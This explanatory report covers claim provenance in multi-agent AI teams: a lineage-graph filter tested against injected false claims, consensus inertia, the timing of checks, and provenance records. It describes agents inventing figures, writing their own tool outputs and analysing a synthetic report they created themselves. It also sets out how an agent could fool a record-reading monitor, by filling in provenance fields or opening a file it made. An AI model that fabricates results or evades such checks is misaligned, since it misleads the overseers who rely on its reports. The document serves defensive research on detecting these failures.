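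A document can also support a sentence that wasn't based on it. The agent that adds citations in Anthropic's research system may find a document that justifies a sentence, but this doesn't prove that the sentence came from that document. Such a citation can help a reader check whether the sentence is true, but it isn't enough for an engineer who wants to know why the system wrote it.

The relations differ in how reliable they are. The harness can record use directly, but whether a source supports a claim is always a judgement. The weakest record is an agent's own statement that it relied on a source. A model's written reasoning is similarly weak evidence, since the model may cite a passage it never used. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from sources to conclusions. They may have missed some, because they expanded their collection from 15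 chosen works and no second person independently checked their classifications.

### The lineage graph

Xie and colleagues apply some of these distinctions while a team is working. Their software intercepts each message before the next agent reads it, without changing how the agents are connected. It keeps a *lineage graph*, in which each node is a claim with its source and time, and links show which claims support or contradict others. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones, and every new claim starts as untrusted, regardless of its source.

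The software first splits the message into claims and compares each with the confirmed part of the graph. A claim that follows from confirmed ones is green and goes through. A claim that contradicts them is red, and the software blocks it. Any other claim is yellow. Suppose the graph contains a confirmed figure of 1,000 registrations for the year before last, and the researcher writes that registrations rose from 1,000 to 1,240. The 1,000 is green, and the 1,240 is yellow because the confirmed claims neither imply nor contradict it.

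What happens to yellow claims depends on the mode:

- *Speed* forwards them with a warning label and records them as unverified.
- *Balanced* checks those from agents with a lot of influence, such as agents that summarise or decide, and treats the rest as Speed does.
- *Strict* checks them all.

To check a claim, the system searches for outside evidence and a language model judges that evidence. If the registry lists 1,240, the claim turns green and later agents can rely on it. The claim turns red if the registry lists 1,060, and stays yellow with its warning if the registry's site is down.

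When a message contains a red claim, the software holds the message back and returns it to the sender with the rejected claim, the evidence against it and an instruction to rewrite. After a set number of attempts, it removes any claim that is still red and sends the rest, so a single dispute can't stop the whole team.

The initial comparison uses a small model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its most dangerous mistake is to mark an unsupported claim green. In a test on hand-labelled claims, it wrongly marked green 2.3% of the claims that should not have passed, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 52 claims, 44 of which should not have passed. If so, the small model made this mistake once and GPT-4o-mini made it nine times.

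### How well it worked

Xie and colleagues tested the software in three of their six frameworks, MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They inserted one malicious claim per run and checked whether it reached the final product. The tasks were data analysis, maths and science questions. For comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending them. Each row below averages 1,080 runs:

| Method | False claim kept out | Claim kept out and task finished | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
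|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 13,212 | 101 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 20,789 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,947 | 179 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 56,314 | 215 |

Going from Speed to Strict almost halves the remaining failures, from 11% to 6%, but takes 2.7 times as many tokens.

A third of these runs used plainly worded claims, which seldom reach the final product even without a defence. The others presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security warning. Self-review kept out 85% of the plain claims but only 6% of the disguised ones, while Strict kept out 93% of the disguised ones. The averages include some poor results in LangGraph, where Strict kept out only 45% of claims presented as security warnings in the science questions, and Speed kept out only 20% of claims presented as policy in the data analysis.

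A filter can also do harm by blocking true information. The table measures this indirectly. Its second column is only one or two points below the first, so few teams stayed safe but left the task unfinished. An existing guard called AGrail, which replaces a whole suspicious message with a placeholder, kept the claim out in 79% of runs, but the team finished the task safely in only 11%. These figures don't measure how many true claims the lineage graph blocked in tasks that the team still finished.

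In the ablations, the defence was weakest when the software identified false claims but did not block or return them. Teams using this version kept the false claim out in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, although it used the most tokens of the versions compared. The figure was 14.4% when the software did no screening or checking, and 40.0% when it judged whole messages instead of single claims.

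This last result casts doubt on whether Speed would stop fabricated results. Speed never looks up a new claim, so it can protect a team only by blocking claims that contradict the graph and labelling uncertain ones. If detection without blocking achieves so little, most of Speed's success probably comes from blocking contradictions. The malicious claims changed details such as the source of a dataset or a condition of the task, which the team's instructions may well have stated. An invented figure such as 1,240 contradicts nothing in the graph, so Speed would forward it with a warning, which the next agent might drop when it rewrites the text. Balanced would do the same unless the researcher counted as influential. Strict would look the figure up either way, but it would need a working registry.

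The software also seems to slow the spread of a false claim more than it stops it. In LangGraph, the probability β that one agent's claim convinces another fell from 0.42 without a defence to 0.07 with Speed and 0.04 with Strict. The share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18% and 4%, respectively. But the fitted chance δ that an agent drops the claim was zero in both defended cases, so βρ(A) remained greater than δ. Under the researchers' equation, this means the claim would keep spreading slowly in a longer project. Because the experiment had so few agents and steps, this result is only a reason to test longer runs.

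### Correcting a claim late

A false claim is easier to block before other agents have built on it. Xie and colleagues call a team's growing resistance to correction as its documents accumulate *consensus inertia*. A false premise becomes a data source in the requirements, then an assumption in the design, then a line of code, and a correction has to overcome all three.

To measure this, they intervened at different steps and counted *polluted rounds*, the amount of erroneous context the team had produced by then. The average was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

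Part of this increase is built into the measure, because the count can only stay level or rise as the team works. The increase slowed from 1.9 between steps 2 and 4 to 1.0 between steps 4 and 6. The numbers are a fair estimate of how much work someone would have to revisit, but they don't show that agents resisted the correction. To test that, researchers would have to give the same correction at different steps and count how many agents dropped the claim. The four-day search for the mailing list in AI Village is better evidence of resistance, though it is a single incident.

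A calculation by Li and colleagues shows how much this resistance matters for the timing of checks. Suppose each step is correct with probability 0.95 if all the earlier ones were. Then 13 steps in a row are all correct with probability 0.95¹³, or 51%, and 14 in a row with probability 49%. A designer who wants at least an even chance of no errors between checks must therefore check every 13 steps, which means eight checks in a task of 100 steps. If each check repairs an existing error with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one of the eight leaves an error unrepaired is at most 3.8%.

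A single check at the end would require less checking than checks along the way and fail less often, at most 1.0% of the time, if it could repair 100 steps of work as reliably as 13. If consensus inertia reduces the chance of repair at the end to 90%, the single check fails up to 9.9% of the time. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any irreversible action, and a check at the end would come too late to prevent one.

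Links between claims make it more practical to correct errors late. If the figure 1,240 turns out to be false, a graph of these links shows that the growth rate of 24% and the phrase "almost a quarter" depend on it. Xie and colleagues can also build their graph afterwards from ordinary logs to find out which agent introduced a false claim.

### A record for 93 sign-ups

Here is what such a record might contain for the claim "93 people signed up", in a hypothetical case like the one in AI Village. The left column shows the record if the agent read the responses to a sign-up form, and the right column shows it if the agent invented the number.

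| Field | Real responses | Invented number |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 93 people signed up | 93 people signed up |
| Observer | Outreach agent, through the form's response page | Outreach agent |
| Raw output | Saved table with 93 rows | *Empty* |
| Time | 10 June, 14:05, when the page loaded | 10 June, 14:05, when the agent sent its message |
| Status | Confirmed | Unverified |

The agent can easily supply an observer and a time for an invented number, so a claim should be stopped when its raw output field is empty. No claim should be marked "confirmed" without raw output that supports it, and no agent should start work that relies on an unverified claim, except to check it. Under these rules, the second agent would ask for the table before anyone wrote to the 93 people.

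The empty field could also have settled whether the Village's mailing list was lost or had never existed, which searching could not. If the harness saves every tool output and no saved output contains such a list, then no agent ever retrieved one. (A person could still have a copy outside the system, so the organisers' denial would have remained useful.)

All this fails if the agent fills in the field itself. It could write a table of 93 plausible names and attach it as the form's response. The agent in *AgentAM* sometimes wrote its tool's results itself, and a record assembled from its text would have contained them as raw output.

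Li and colleagues prove that if two runs leave exactly the same record but only one is acceptable, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both, because it must give the same answer to the same input. Adding more reviewers who read the same record does not remove this limit. The proof is about whether a system has kept to its goal, but the same reasoning applies to telling a real table from a perfect imitation.

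The harness can detect whether a call ran. If it records the observer, the raw output and the time, and the agent writes only the claim and a reference to the output, an honest run and an invented one will leave different records. The agent must not be able to edit the fields the harness writes or add files where the harness saves outputs.

The remaining loophole is that an agent can create a file of invented sign-ups and then open it with a genuine tool call, much like the agent in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* that analysed its own synthetic report. The harness would correctly log that the agent had read a file with 93 rows, so the record also has to show what created the file. Wang and colleagues use a separate relation for this, called Generate.

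People may also alter a log after the event. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs from *tamper-evident* ones, which reveal later changes, and from *attested* ones. None of the descriptions they reviewed establishes that a log has either protection. Without one, readers must trust whoever holds the log, which matters most when agents belong to different companies. Even a tamper-evident log would not expose an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

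A genuine, unaltered output can still fail to support the claim. Yang and colleagues described a live service whose health check was real but examined an older version of the code. All five fields would have been filled in for that service, so a deployment record also needs a field for the version.
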